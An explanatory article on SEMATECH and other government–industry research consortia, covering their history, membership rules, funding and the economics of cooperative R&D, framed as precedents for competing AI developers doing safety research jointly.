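# SEMATECH and other government–industry research consortia as precedents for joint AI safety research

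## What SEMATECH and similar consortia were

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was an American research organisation in which fourteen competing chipmakers and the US Department of Defense shared the cost of finding better ways to manufacture computer chips. The firms founded it in 1987, federal funding ended in the mid-1990s, and a university system in New York absorbed it in 2015. It is the best known of a group of consortia, mostly American and Japanese, in which rival firms did part of their research together with government help.

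People who work on AI safety have recently taken an interest in these consortia. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They compete with one another, and each also studies how to keep its models from doing harm. Some people would like them to do this safety work jointly, and cite SEMATECH as a model. SEMATECH and similar consortia provide only indirect evidence about whether companies that compete on a technology can research its safety together, because safety was not their purpose.

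Four terms come up often in writing about consortia, and they can be explained with the example of competing winegrowers who all lose grapes to the same mildew. Research on stopping the mildew is *pre-competitive*, meaning that the growers are willing to share the results because they compete on the wine they later make with them. If the growers hire a plant scientist together and give her a trial vineyard, they have formed a *research consortium*, an organisation through which several firms fund or carry out research together while competing in the market. If one grower instead runs the trials alone, the neighbours can see which vines stay healthy, and the benefit they get without paying is a *spillover*. A neighbour who therefore leaves all future trials to others is *free riding*, which means benefiting from research that others pay for while contributing little or nothing.

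Whether a subject counts as pre-competitive depends on the firms as much as on the subject. A firm that sells a solution to a problem, for example, has reason not to share what it knows about that problem. SEMATECH's founders treated manufacturing knowledge as pre-competitive. In *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, a report to Congress on the consortium's first year, Mayer (1989) described its only product as "generic technology", meaning knowledge of how to make chips in general rather than the design of any particular chip.

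### The Japanese example and the American decline

The inspiration was largely Japanese. In the mid-1970s Japan was opening its computer market to foreign competition, and its government feared for domestic computer makers. It set up the VLSI (very large scale integration) Project to improve the manufacture of mainframe chips, which involved packing a great many circuits onto each chip. According to Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, observers later credited this project and parallel ones at the state telephone company NTT with letting Japanese chipmakers catch up with American ones. Flamm and Wang write a little more cautiously in *SEMATECH Revisited* that people in both countries perceived the VLSI work as having greatly advanced Japanese producers, a perception that was enough to influence the politics of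 the 1980s.

Mayer reports that the world market share of US merchant chipmakers, meaning firms that make chips mainly to sell them, fell from 57 percent in 1981 to 43 percent in 1986. By 1986 only two of these firms still made DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. The companies that supplied American chipmakers with machinery also lost ground, falling from 70 percent of the world market in 1982 to 59 percent in 1987.

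Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later described what had gone wrong in an account that appears in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). Chips are made in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In American plants, 80 to 90 percent of wafers made it through the production line, compared with 98 percent in Japanese plants. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time. Moore thought that American firms were doing excellent work on devices but were weak in manufacturing, which partly explains why they could imagine working on manufacturing together.

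Accounts differed more on who was to blame for the losses. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder and SEMATECH's first chief executive, blamed Japanese firms. In *A Fierce New Era of World Competition*, a speech to materials scientists, he said they had begun selling chips in America below cost in 1984 and that this had cost US companies $2 billion. Mayer also puts merchant producers' losses in 1985 and 1986 at $2 billion, but partly blames a worldwide slump in demand and adds that Japanese chipmakers lost heavily too. The Japanese firms kept their plants running, priced aggressively and came out of the slump with a larger market share.

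The military argument turned the industry's troubles into a federal programme. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, issued a report on what it called semiconductor dependency. In Mayer's summary, the board reasoned roughly that American forces rely on better electronics to offset larger enemy numbers, and that the Defense Department buys too small a share of US firms' chips to keep the industry at the leading edge through its own orders. Only a commercially strong domestic industry could therefore guarantee the military a supply of the best chips. The trade publication Tech Monitor, drawing on the *New York Times*, reported some of the evidence then circulating: the National Security Agency depended on a single Japanese company for the ceramic packages around its chips, and NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu were keeping their fastest chips for their own supercomputers.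 The board wanted the Pentagon to spend almost $2 billion over five years.

Moore recalled that chipmakers were very independent and preferred to deal with the government only as a customer, until Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor persuaded the others to consider acting collectively. Their trade association took the idea of a manufacturing consortium to Washington before the Defense Science Board took it up. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a policy paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the wider dispute the proposal set off over whether the US government should promote particular industries at all. The proposal's supporters won, and Congress allowed the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million a year.

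The industry had some experience of cooperation before SEMATECH. In 1982 it created the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which pays for university research. At about the same time, American computer and chip companies set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which ran its own laboratories in Austin, Texas. A 1984 law reduced the antitrust risk of joint research, and firms in many industries had registered more than 575 consortia under it by the end of 1995, according to Ham and colleagues. SEMATECH differed from the others mainly in its size and political prominence.

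### The consortium in Austin

SEMATECH was established as a non-profit corporation in August 1987. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, list its members as Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Some members' main business was selling chips, while others, such as IBM, made chips largely for their own machines, so not every pair of members competed directly. Accounts differ on whether SEMATECH had thirteen or fourteen founders. Flamm and Wang count thirteen charter members in 1987 and fourteen members in 1988. An early Tech Monitor item on the expected founders names every firm on the list except NCR, so NCR probably joined later.

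SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half. The consortium based itself in Austin and built a chip factory there in less than half the usual time. The factory was for learning, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. Its by-laws also barred any involvement in how individual members developed, priced or marketed their products.

SEMATECH's main goal was to demonstrate factory-scale production of chips with lines 0.35 microns wide by 1993 (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Narrower lines fit more circuitry on a chip, and the most advanced chips then in mass production had lines around 0.8 microns wide. Mayer estimated that meeting the goal would put SEMATECH six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign chipmakers, and three years ahead of where most American merchant firms would get on their own. This was ambitious,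 since even a six-month lead was substantial in the chip business. The goal was also commercial. The Defense Department could use the results in its own chip plants and pass them to its contractors for military work, but national security was supposed to benefit mostly from a healthy industry.

### Who could not join

Only US-owned companies could join SEMATECH, so the American subsidiaries of foreign firms did not qualify. The purpose was to rebuild the domestic industry, and Mayer lists the rule among the steps SEMATECH took to slow the transfer of its technology to foreign competitors.

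At least one Japanese company asked to join anyway, in 1988, but sources disagree about which. Irwin and Klenow say in passing, without citing a source, that SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's US subsidiary. Flamm and Wang say the company was NEC, which had a plant in the United States. A Tech Monitor report from the time, again relying on the *New York Times*, supports Flamm and Wang. According to the report, NEC wanted to join and was offering some of its own process technology, and Noyce, then new in the job, had replied that SEMATECH was for the benefit of the American taxpayer and American industry. NEC is the better-supported answer, though Hitachi may have asked as well.

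The critics whom Tech Monitor cited had a reasonable point. SEMATECH worked on process technology, the very field in which Japan led, so its members could have learned from NEC. IBM and Texas Instruments were making their latest chips in Japan with local staff, and most of the big Japanese firms manufactured in America, so it was hard to see how a membership rule would keep knowledge inside national borders. Members could also still form joint ventures with foreign partners, which was a large loophole in the rule. But the American restriction was not unusual. A 1992 National Academies report noted that international participation had been rare in large government-sponsored consortia, citing SEMATECH and the VLSI Project as examples.

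### From national project to international body

The government initially committed for five years, then extended the arrangement, partly because, by Moore's account, the consortium had lost time at the start working out what to do. Three members left in 1992 and 1993. In 1994, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), SEMATECH's board decided to decline federal money after fiscal year 1996.

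Accounts differ slightly on who ended the subsidy. Moore described it as the industry's own decision, which surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". Flamm and Wang call it mutual agreement. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit understanding, dating from 1987, that federal funding would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded. If so, the board gave up money it was about to lose anyway. The government had contributed about $850 million by then, according to Moore.

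The ban on foreign members ended at about the same time because the next step in manufacturing was so expensive. The industry wanted to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre wafers, which hold more chips. Ham and colleagues put the likely cost of developing the new tools at more than $10 billion, against roughly $1 billion for the previous generation. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and had not found it worth the expense. So in 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary for the 300-millimetre work and opened it to European, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers. The members, thirteen firms in all, paid for it without government help.

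In April 1998 this grew into International SEMATECH. Semiconductor Digest reported that Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were joining, that Samsung and LG Semicon had declined, and that Japanese companies had not been invited. The consortium had refused NEC a decade earlier. It now included foreign companies, but still excluded those from Japan, whose success had prompted its creation. Japanese chipmakers had their own body for the new wafers, Selete. In 1999 the original SEMATECH restructured itself into the international organisation.

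SEMATECH moved to Albany, New York, in 2007 and broke up in 2015. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*, Intel confirmed in March that it had left, Samsung and TSMC followed, and in May the State University of New York Polytechnic Institute took over what remained.

### The model in other industries

People were recommending that other industries copy SEMATECH before it had produced much. Mayer noted in 1989 that discussions of superconductors and high-definition television often cited "the SEMATECH model", and advised treating it with care because its early progress had rested on conditions that might be missing elsewhere. Nearly everyone agreed that the industry mattered to the country's military and economic strength. The industry was large, and its biggest firms took an active part. The federal agency in charge was skilled and wanted the commercial goals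 to succeed. The technical goals were far enough from finished products for rivals to cooperate on them, yet close enough to be useful within a few years. The council behind Mayer's report also used it to recommend another $100 million for SEMATECH, so it had no motive to play the model down. CSIS points out that Congress still used much the same design in 2022, when it provided for a National Semiconductor Technology Center.

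The most prominent similar effort outside the chip industry was the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV), which President Clinton launched on 29 September 1993. It joined the three big American carmakers, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, with several federal agencies, including the Departments of Commerce and Energy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (1997) lists its three goals: to make American car manufacturing more competitive, to apply useful results from ongoing research to ordinary cars, and to develop a car with up to three times the fuel efficiency of a comparable 1994 family saloon. The third goal got most of the attention. It called for a car that would do about 80 miles to the gallon without being smaller, performing worse or costing more to own, with concept cars by 2000 and pre-production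 prototypes by 2004.

The carmakers' partnership with the government differed from SEMATECH. The chipmakers had agreed to work on manufacturing methods and not on the chips themselves, whereas the carmakers and the government set a target product and a date. Their purpose was also different, since a car that burns a third of the fuel benefits even people who never buy one. Safety was included only as a requirement that the new cars meet or exceed federal safety and emissions rules.

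## Why competing firms would pay for research together

Economists give two main reasons why competing firms would pay for research together, and the winegrowers with mildew illustrate both. A grower who tests treatments on her own weighs the cost of the trials against the grapes she will save, but ignores the grapes her neighbours will save by copying her. If the growers set their research budgets together, they can count the grapes saved in every vineyard, which Flamm and Wang call *coordination*. The second reason, *information sharing*, applies even if growers can't see what their neighbours are doing. Five growers working in secret may each pay for the same trial, when they could pay for it once and share the results.

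Firms can coordinate their research spending, share their results, or do both. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) follows the economists Kamien, Muller and Zang in naming these arrangements. In an R&D cartel, firms agree on how much each will spend but keep their results to themselves. ("Cartel" here refers only to research budgets, not to prices.) In a research joint venture, they share all their results, but each decides alone what to spend. In a joint-venture cartel, they agree on spending and share all their results.

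### When rivals learn from each other's research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of coordination. Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its cost per unit, and then chooses how much to produce. The price depends on their combined output. The firms always compete when choosing output, and the model compares the results when they choose their research separately with the results when they choose it jointly.

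Each firm's research also helps the other. If firm 2's research takes a dollar off its own unit cost, it takes β dollars off firm 1's. This *spillover coefficient* β runs from 0, where the rival learns nothing, to 1, where the rival learns everything. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore

c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost before any research and x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' amounts of research. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output. Research of amount x costs γx²/2, so each further saving costs more than the last.

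The way to solve the model is to start from the second stage. Once both firms know their costs, firm 1 does best by producing

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The important term is 2β − 1, which gives the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1's sales. Each unit of firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β, but it also lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which makes firm 2 a tougher competitor. In this model a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect is 2β − 1. This is positive if β is above 0.5 and negative if it is below.

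A firm that chooses its research alone considers only what the research does for its own sales, which is the 2 − β in the formula. Firms that choose jointly also count the effect on each other, and (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β. The amounts of research they settle on differ only in that respect:

separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)(1 + β)]

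Cooperation raises research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, when β is greater than 0.5, and lowers it when β is less than 0.5.

Suppose a chip costs $100 to make before any research, nobody would pay more than $200 for it, b is 1 and γ is 4. If β is 0.8, each firm acting alone does enough research to cut its unit cost by about $7.60, while two firms that plan together agree on about $12.20 each. If β is 0.2, the figures are about $11.40 alone and $7.20 together. When spillovers are low, much of the point of research is to win customers from the other firm, and two firms that plan together have no reason to pay for that.

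Hinloopen adds other situations in which firms might agree to do less research. The new product might only replace ones they already sell, or competition might be so strong that customers would get all the benefit. If only the first firm to finish would make any money, the firms may also prefer not to race.

So the kind of research a consortium does matters a great deal. In an erratum published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that firms find it harder to keep the results of generic, pre-competitive research to themselves than those of specific development work, so β, the spillover rate, is probably higher for generic research. That gives a theoretical reason for SEMATECH's restriction to general manufacturing knowledge. Safety research that every AI developer could use would also have a high β.

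The 0.5 threshold is specific to this model, though. In Hinloopen's more general version, whether cooperation raises research also depends on the number of firms and how similar their products are. If the products differ, one firm's lower costs take fewer sales from the other, so cooperation raises research at a lower level of spillover. Some of SEMATECH's members hardly competed with one another, so the threshold for those pairs may have been well below 0.5.

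A more technical problem arises when spillovers are large. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) argues that the model is then of doubtful validity. In the model, two firms that learn everything from each other get more out of a given research budget than one firm would get by spending all of it, because their savings add up. In practice, the two firms would sometimes discover the same thing. The general point, that cooperation raises research when a firm's research would benefit its rivals and lowers it when it would hurt them, doesn't depend on this assumption.

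### Binding and voluntary contributions

In the 1988 model, the firms agree on budgets but do not change how much they learn from each other. A joint venture that shares everything also increases how much they learn, raising β to 1. Whether this is good for research depends on whether the members have to contribute.

A firm's *effective R&D* is its own research plus the part of others' research that is useful to it. Flamm and Wang report that, in the theoretical literature, effective R&D is highest in a joint venture with binding contributions and lowest in one where each member decides how much to pay. The comparison covers four possible arrangements, the three that Hinloopen names plus no cooperation.

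If a firm shares all its results, spending another dollar on research lowers its rivals' costs as much as its own, so it gains no advantage over them. It also receives its rivals' results whether or not it pays for any research itself. Both facts encourage it to free ride. A binding agreement reverses this incentive, because a firm that agrees to spend an extra dollar knows the others will too, and it benefits from every dollar spent. In the chip example above, with a β of 0.5, research without full sharing lowers each firm's unit cost by about $14.30, whether or not the firms coordinate. The saving falls to $12.50 if they share everything but contribute voluntarily, and rises to $28.60 if they share everything and bind themselves to a joint budget.

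An agreement of this kind also avoids a dilemma that Hinloopen takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Society benefits if new knowledge spreads, but a firm that expects its knowledge to spread has less reason to pay for it. If firms share the cost before the research starts, the results can spread freely among them without weakening their incentive to fund it, though the dilemma remains for firms outside the group.

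The result for binding contributions seems more robust than the one for voluntary contributions. Kamien, Muller and Zang first derived both for research that lowers production costs. Yang (2019), in *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D*, reworked the four cases for research that improves the product. The joint venture with coordinated budgets again did best, producing the highest product quality. Quality was lowest under ordinary competition if spillovers were strong and under an R&D cartel if they were weak, so voluntary sharing was no longer the worst choice. The firms in an industry also may not all need to belong to the same venture. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that two rival joint-venture cartels can sometimes lead to lower prices than a single one.

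SEMATECH's members paid dues according to a fixed rule, so they could not choose to contribute a token amount. But no firm had to join, and members could leave after giving two years' notice. They also continued their own research, in which they competed and tried to keep their results secret. As Flamm and Wang point out, the models generally assume that every firm in the industry takes part, and the ones they review leave out the government subsidy.

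### Two explanations of SEMATECH

Irwin and Klenow turned the two motives into rival hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. According to the *commitment hypothesis*, the consortium made members spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise have left to the others. According to the *sharing hypothesis*, it let them spend less because they stopped duplicating one another's work.

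For a member of the consortium, they write effective R&D as

effective R&D = own research + (1 + λ)θ × members' total contributions

Here λ is the rate at which the government matches the members' money, so λ = 1 means the government adds a dollar for every dollar they contribute. θ measures how useful the joint work is to the firm. If θ is 0.1, a dollar spent at the consortium is worth as much to the firm as ten cents spent in its own laboratory. θ can differ between firms, and Irwin and Klenow suggest that the members who left may have been those with a low θ.

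Suppose there are 14 equal members and each pays dues of 1 percent of its sales. The dues total 14 percent of one member's sales, and the government's match doubles this to 28 percent. With θ at 0.1, the joint work is worth 2.8 percent of sales to each member. Because the dues are fixed, they do not change a firm's gain or cost from spending one more dollar in its own laboratory. Each member therefore aims for the same effective R&D as before and cuts its own research by 2.8 percent of sales. After adding the 1 percent in dues, its total spending falls by 1.8 percent of sales.

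These are substantial savings. SEMATECH's members spent about 10 percent of their sales on research before joining. In the example, a member would then spend 7.2 percent on its own research and 1 percent on dues, and would know just as much as before. The true value of θ is uncertain, but it can't have been very high, because at 0.36 the joint work would have replaced all of a member's own research, and the members still did most of their research themselves.

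The commitment hypothesis predicts that total spending rises. The largest possible rise is 1 percent of sales, the amount of the dues, if a member paid them and cut nothing else. For all members together, that would have been about $100 million a year. Both effects could also operate at once. If θ is 0.1, the change in a member's total spending could then be anywhere from a fall of 1.8 percent of sales to a rise of 1 percent.

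Profits are less useful for distinguishing the hypotheses, because both imply that members gain. Under the sharing hypothesis, members get the same knowledge for less money. Under the commitment hypothesis, they earn more as a group because they set a joint budget that reflects benefits each would have ignored. An outside firm that can copy the results may gain even more than the members.

Irwin and Klenow thought the case for a subsidy depended on which hypothesis about SEMATECH's purpose was right. If it existed to fund research with large spillovers, each firm had reason to stay out and let others pay. Government money could then help keep the consortium together and compensate members for benefits that reached non-members. A *holdback*, a rule that delays non-members' access to equipment or knowledge the consortium has paid for, could also help keep it together. But if the purpose was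 to avoid duplicating research, firms already had enough private reason to cooperate. They would need a minimum contribution, since otherwise each would pay next to nothing and use the others' results, but they could agree on that without a subsidy. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members' research spending had fallen, and took this as support for the second hypothesis.

### Why a fall in spending proves less than it seems to

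Flamm and Wang accept that sharing would tend to reduce spending, but think a reduction shows much less than Irwin and Klenow believed. In the 1988 model, firms that commit to joint budgets spend less if β is low, so commitment could also explain a fall in spending. Even when commitment raises spending, the total falls if sharing lowers it by more.

The formula for effective R&D also assumes that joint research substitutes for a firm's own research, meaning that SEMATECH did work its members would otherwise have done themselves. Irwin and Klenow acknowledged this assumption. Flamm and Wang find it no more plausible than the opposite assumption, that the two are complements and each makes the other more worthwhile.

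In one example, two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a final project of their own. Each preliminary project costs $20 million, each final project costs $50 million, and each company would earn $100 million at the end. A company working alone would spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither company starts. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $30 million for it and $50 million for its own project, and makes a profit of $20 million. The industry's research spending rises from zero to $160 million, even though the companies share results only to avoid duplication and nothing spills over from one company's private research to the other. I think this is a convincing answer to the claim that such sharing must reduce spending, although it doesn't show that SEMATECH's projects were like this.

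*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint research alongside their own. In the model, the two kinds of research reinforce each other, and the joint share of the total rises with spillovers.

Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, give a further reason not to judge a consortium by how much its members spend. In their model, only one of many approaches to a problem will work, and nobody knows which. Two firms working separately pay for some of the same approaches. Working jointly, they can pay for each approach once and use some of the savings to try others, so their chance of success can rise while their total spending falls, even without spillovers. Joint ventures improve the odds when competition between the firms is mild or when borrowing is expensive. If competition is intense and money is easy to raise,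 the firms keep the savings and try fewer approaches than they would have separately.

Flamm and Wang also reject the idea that a subsidy needs spillovers to justify it. They rely on Arrow's 1962 argument that even an inventor with a perfect patent usually cannot charge every customer the most that customer would pay. Some of the benefit therefore goes to customers, and the inventor may turn down research that would have been worth its cost to society. A subsidy could correct this. But later economists found that firms racing for a patent can also do too much research, so Arrow's argument shows only that evidence of sharing cannot rule out a subsidy, not that subsidies are justified in general.

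Their last objection concerns the long run, when new firms can enter the industry. In the extreme case, joint research is just as useful as a firm's own and the government pays nothing. Each dollar spent at a consortium of 14 firms then replaces a dollar in each of the 14 members' laboratories, so the industry's spending falls by $13. The members make the same products at lower cost, and their higher profits attract new firms that do their own research. Total spending therefore falls by less than $13, and effective R&D across the industry may even rise. It is hard to say how much this mattered for SEMATECH, because it depends on whether new firms can enter, and the high cost of chip factories may keep them out.

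### When joining pays

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for joining. Suppose the members together pay S for joint research and divide the bill equally, so that each of N members pays S/N. Flamm and Wang use β again here, but now for the amount of a member's own research that each dollar of S replaces. Membership saves a firm βS and costs it S/N. It is worth joining if

βS > S/N, or β > 1/N

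With 14 members, 1/N is about 0.07, so each member gains if a dollar of joint research is worth more than about seven cents to it. Irwin and Klenow write this value as β = (1 + λ)θ, so a dollar-for-dollar match (λ = 1) doubles it. With that match, a firm gains from joining if θ is above about 0.036. The worked example uses a θ of 0.1, nearly three times that threshold.

The condition treats a firm outside the consortium as getting nothing from it. If β is 0.2 but an outsider can get 0.15 without paying, membership adds only 0.05, which is less than the required 0.07, and the firm should stay out. A holdback makes joining more attractive by reducing what outsiders get. The condition also changes if members pay different amounts, as SEMATECH's did, because each firm must then compare β with its own share of the bill. A firm that paid a fifth of the dues would need at least 20 cents' worth of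 useful research from every dollar the consortium spent.

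## How the costs were divided between members and government

SEMATECH charged each member 1 percent of its yearly semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Firms with chip sales below $100 million therefore paid more than 1 percent, and firms with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. The table applies these rules to three firms. The last column assumes each firm spends 10 percent of its sales on research, which is about what members spent before they joined.

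| Semiconductor sales | Yearly dues | Dues as share of sales | Dues as share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | 20% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% | 5% |

Small firms disliked this schedule, and Irwin and Klenow report that many others criticised it too. Executives of smaller chipmakers, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin, where engineers on loan from members made up over half of the technical staff. Small firms that joined might also have had little influence on the research.

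The small firms had a real grievance. Their $1 million in dues could be considered a low price for access to about $200 million of research a year, but they had less use for that research than larger firms did. If two firms have similar costs per dollar of sales, a method that cuts manufacturing costs by 1 percent saves sixty times as much for a firm selling $3 billion of chips as for one selling $50 million. The larger firm paid only fifteen times as much in dues.

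Still, the minimum limited free riding, and the maximum kept the largest firms from dominating. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study, describes an early version of the rule under which no company could supply more than 15 percent of the total funding. The $15 million maximum was half that share, or 7.5 percent of a $200 million budget. The early plan also counted chips that a company made for its own products as sales, which mattered for firms such as IBM.

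Membership probably cost companies more than their dues. Intel said it invested about $17 million a year in SEMATECH, which was more than the maximum dues, so its figure may include the salaries of the engineers it lent to the consortium.

### The federal half

The Defense Department provided up to $100 million a year in matching funds, paid in proportion to what the members contributed. Under the U.S. Code's Cooperative Research Program, federal, state and local money together could cover no more than 50 percent of SEMATECH's research costs in any year, so money from Texas could not reduce the members' share below half.

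The members had put in $40 million by May 1988, when the Pentagon released its first $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected an even split between the members and government at all levels from 1989 to 1993.

The government's money came as grants. CSIS considers this important because SEMATECH's plans changed a good deal, and a normal defence contract would have tied it to a fixed programme of work and rigid milestones. Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO 1992) reported that the Secretary of Defense gave oversight to the department's research agency, DARPA, in April 1988. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, named stable funding as one of the conditions for its success, though he thought attracting the best people mattered even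 more. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, he explained that the President's budget included SEMATECH each year, so it didn't have to compete for money inside an agency.

### What the Congressional Budget Office expected

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) studied the SEMATECH proposal in September 1987, while Congress was still deciding whether to take part. The plan then was to spend $1.5 billion over six years, with the federal government paying about $600 million. CBO asked what the public would gain from the federal money that the chipmakers would not have provided anyway, and considered three possible benefits.

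The first was national security. Webre expected little direct military benefit in the near term, even though the Defense Department would probably provide most of the money. The military's demand for imported chips was only 0.1 percent of world output, so the Pentagon could have stockpiled chips or built its own plants. Webre thought either option would cost more than SEMATECH without preserving the engineering knowledge that weapons makers drew from a healthy commercial industry.

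Spillovers within the industry made a stronger case. Webre cited research showing that firms that introduced a radically new device kept the largest market share in about three quarters of cases, while those that improved an existing device lost it in about two thirds. Companies thus had reason to spend on novel designs and neglect gradual improvements, which rivals could easily copy. Manufacturing suffered most, receiving only 10 to 15 percent of the about $2 billion a year that chipmakers spent on research.

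Cheaper chips would also help every industry that used them. Studies of industrial research had found that society's return averaged about twice the investing firm's. Webre pointed out that the government could learn little about any one project from an average, and could not use it to decide when to stop spending. Federal agencies were already spending $400 million to $500 million a year on semiconductor research, though mostly for military purposes such as chips that could survive a nuclear war.

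Webre estimated that SEMATECH would raise American spending on research into commercial chip manufacturing by about a third. This assumes that members would pay their dues with new money, but Webre acknowledged that they might cut research on product design instead. Irwin and Klenow later estimated that members reduced their total research spending, which suggests that some of the money was not new, but their estimate does not show whether members cut manufacturing or design research.

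Several of the risks in the study concerned who would benefit. Members would keep gains that taxpayers had helped pay for if the results spread too slowly, and foreign competitors would get them if the results spread too quickly. Webre worried more about the results spreading too quickly, partly because American chipmakers had plants abroad and could use them there. One remedy was to charge royalties on a rising scale, lowest for American non-members producing at home and highest for foreign firms, but it would have been very hard to stop a company from using in one country what it had learned in another.

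It was also unclear whether the firms would keep paying once business improved. An earlier joint effort by American chipmakers, Operation Leapfrog, had collapsed during the boom of 1983 and 1984.

Webre also worried that if Congress paid for SEMATECH, other struggling industries might come to regard such programmes as an entitlement. Federal support for commercial research did grow soon afterwards. The budget of the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which gave companies research grants, rose from $10 million in 1990 to $36 million in 1991, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992). The magazine objected to the trend and thought SEMATECH's record should have served as a warning.

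The choice of agency was awkward. The Defense Department knew more about chips than any other part of the government, but it was used to buying performance at almost any price, whereas SEMATECH's purpose was to make chips more cheaply. The department planned to pay $1,200 each for fast gallium arsenide memory chips, when a fast commercial version cost $20 or less. The alternative was an interagency committee with a full-time staff of seven. Congress chose the Defense Department. Funding SEMATECH through grants reduced the danger Webre had described, because it let the industry set the programme.

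CBO does not make recommendations, but Webre concluded that the chip industry might be as good a candidate as any for this kind of support.

### The end of the subsidy

SEMATECH's members had always expected to take over the full cost. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that the members, with help from firms they had yet to recruit, would do so after four more years of Pentagon funding. It took longer. Supporters campaigned for another five years of federal money, and Congress renewed the funding in 1993.

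DARPA had already begun to reduce its support for SEMATECH. Tech Monitor reported that the agency planned to spend $80 million a year on chip-manufacturing research but to divide it between SEMATECH, individual companies and universities. The agency reasoned that the consortium was no longer new and that the industry should start paying for the work. In 1994, SEMATECH's board decided to give up federal money after fiscal year 1996, which the government also wanted. The federal contribution still totaled about $850 million, some 40 percent more than the 1987 plan had called for.

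After the subsidy ended, SEMATECH's budget fell by less than the government had been contributing. In 1998 Tech Monitor put the budget at about $140 million a year, all of it private. Members had previously contributed around $100 million, half the total, so private contributions seem to have risen by about $40 million, although new foreign members may have supplied part of the increase. Motorola was paying $20 million a year and had 20 staff on site. Its payment exceeded the old maximum for dues, so either the schedule had changed or the figure covered more than dues.

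The other members' payments are harder to establish because International SEMATECH kept its dues secret. Semiconductor Digest calculated an average of $5.3 million per company by dividing a budget of about $80 million among 15 companies. That budget covered both International SEMATECH and its programme on larger wafers.

### The vehicle partnership's accounts

PNGV had no dues and no common fund. President Clinton announced it without a new law, and Congress never gave it an appropriation. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000) had to estimate the federal contribution from the records of five agencies. Its estimate was about $1.25 billion for fiscal years 1995 to 1999, or about $250 million a year, which is more than SEMATECH's entire annual budget. The table gives the estimates in millions of dollars, with totals added.

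| Agency | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 121.2 | 119.6 | 121.0 | 122.7 | 134.1 | 618.6 |
| National Science Foundation | 53.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 257.9 |
| Department of Commerce | 63.3 | 72.5 | 41.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 238.9 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 29.0 | 87.5 |
| Department of Transportation | 5.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 43.5 |

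All of this money belonged to programmes that predated the partnership, though some of them worked closely with the carmakers. About 55 percent, or $690 million, paid for research that was directly relevant to PNGV's goals and that its technical teams coordinated. Another 3 percent was relevant but uncoordinated. The remaining 42 percent went to research that was at best indirectly relevant, and GAO found no evidence that the partnership had much influence on it.

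Most of this last group came from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, where the Advanced Technology Program was the main source. The foundation did not keep a list of relevant grants, so it judged how many in a sample from one year were related to PNGV and applied the result to all its grants in every year. The carmakers said they could not find out enough about either agency's projects to tell whether they were useful. The Commerce Department defended including them, but GAO's view that the total may overstate federal support is more convincing, because the carmakers could hardly have planned their work around research they knew so little about.

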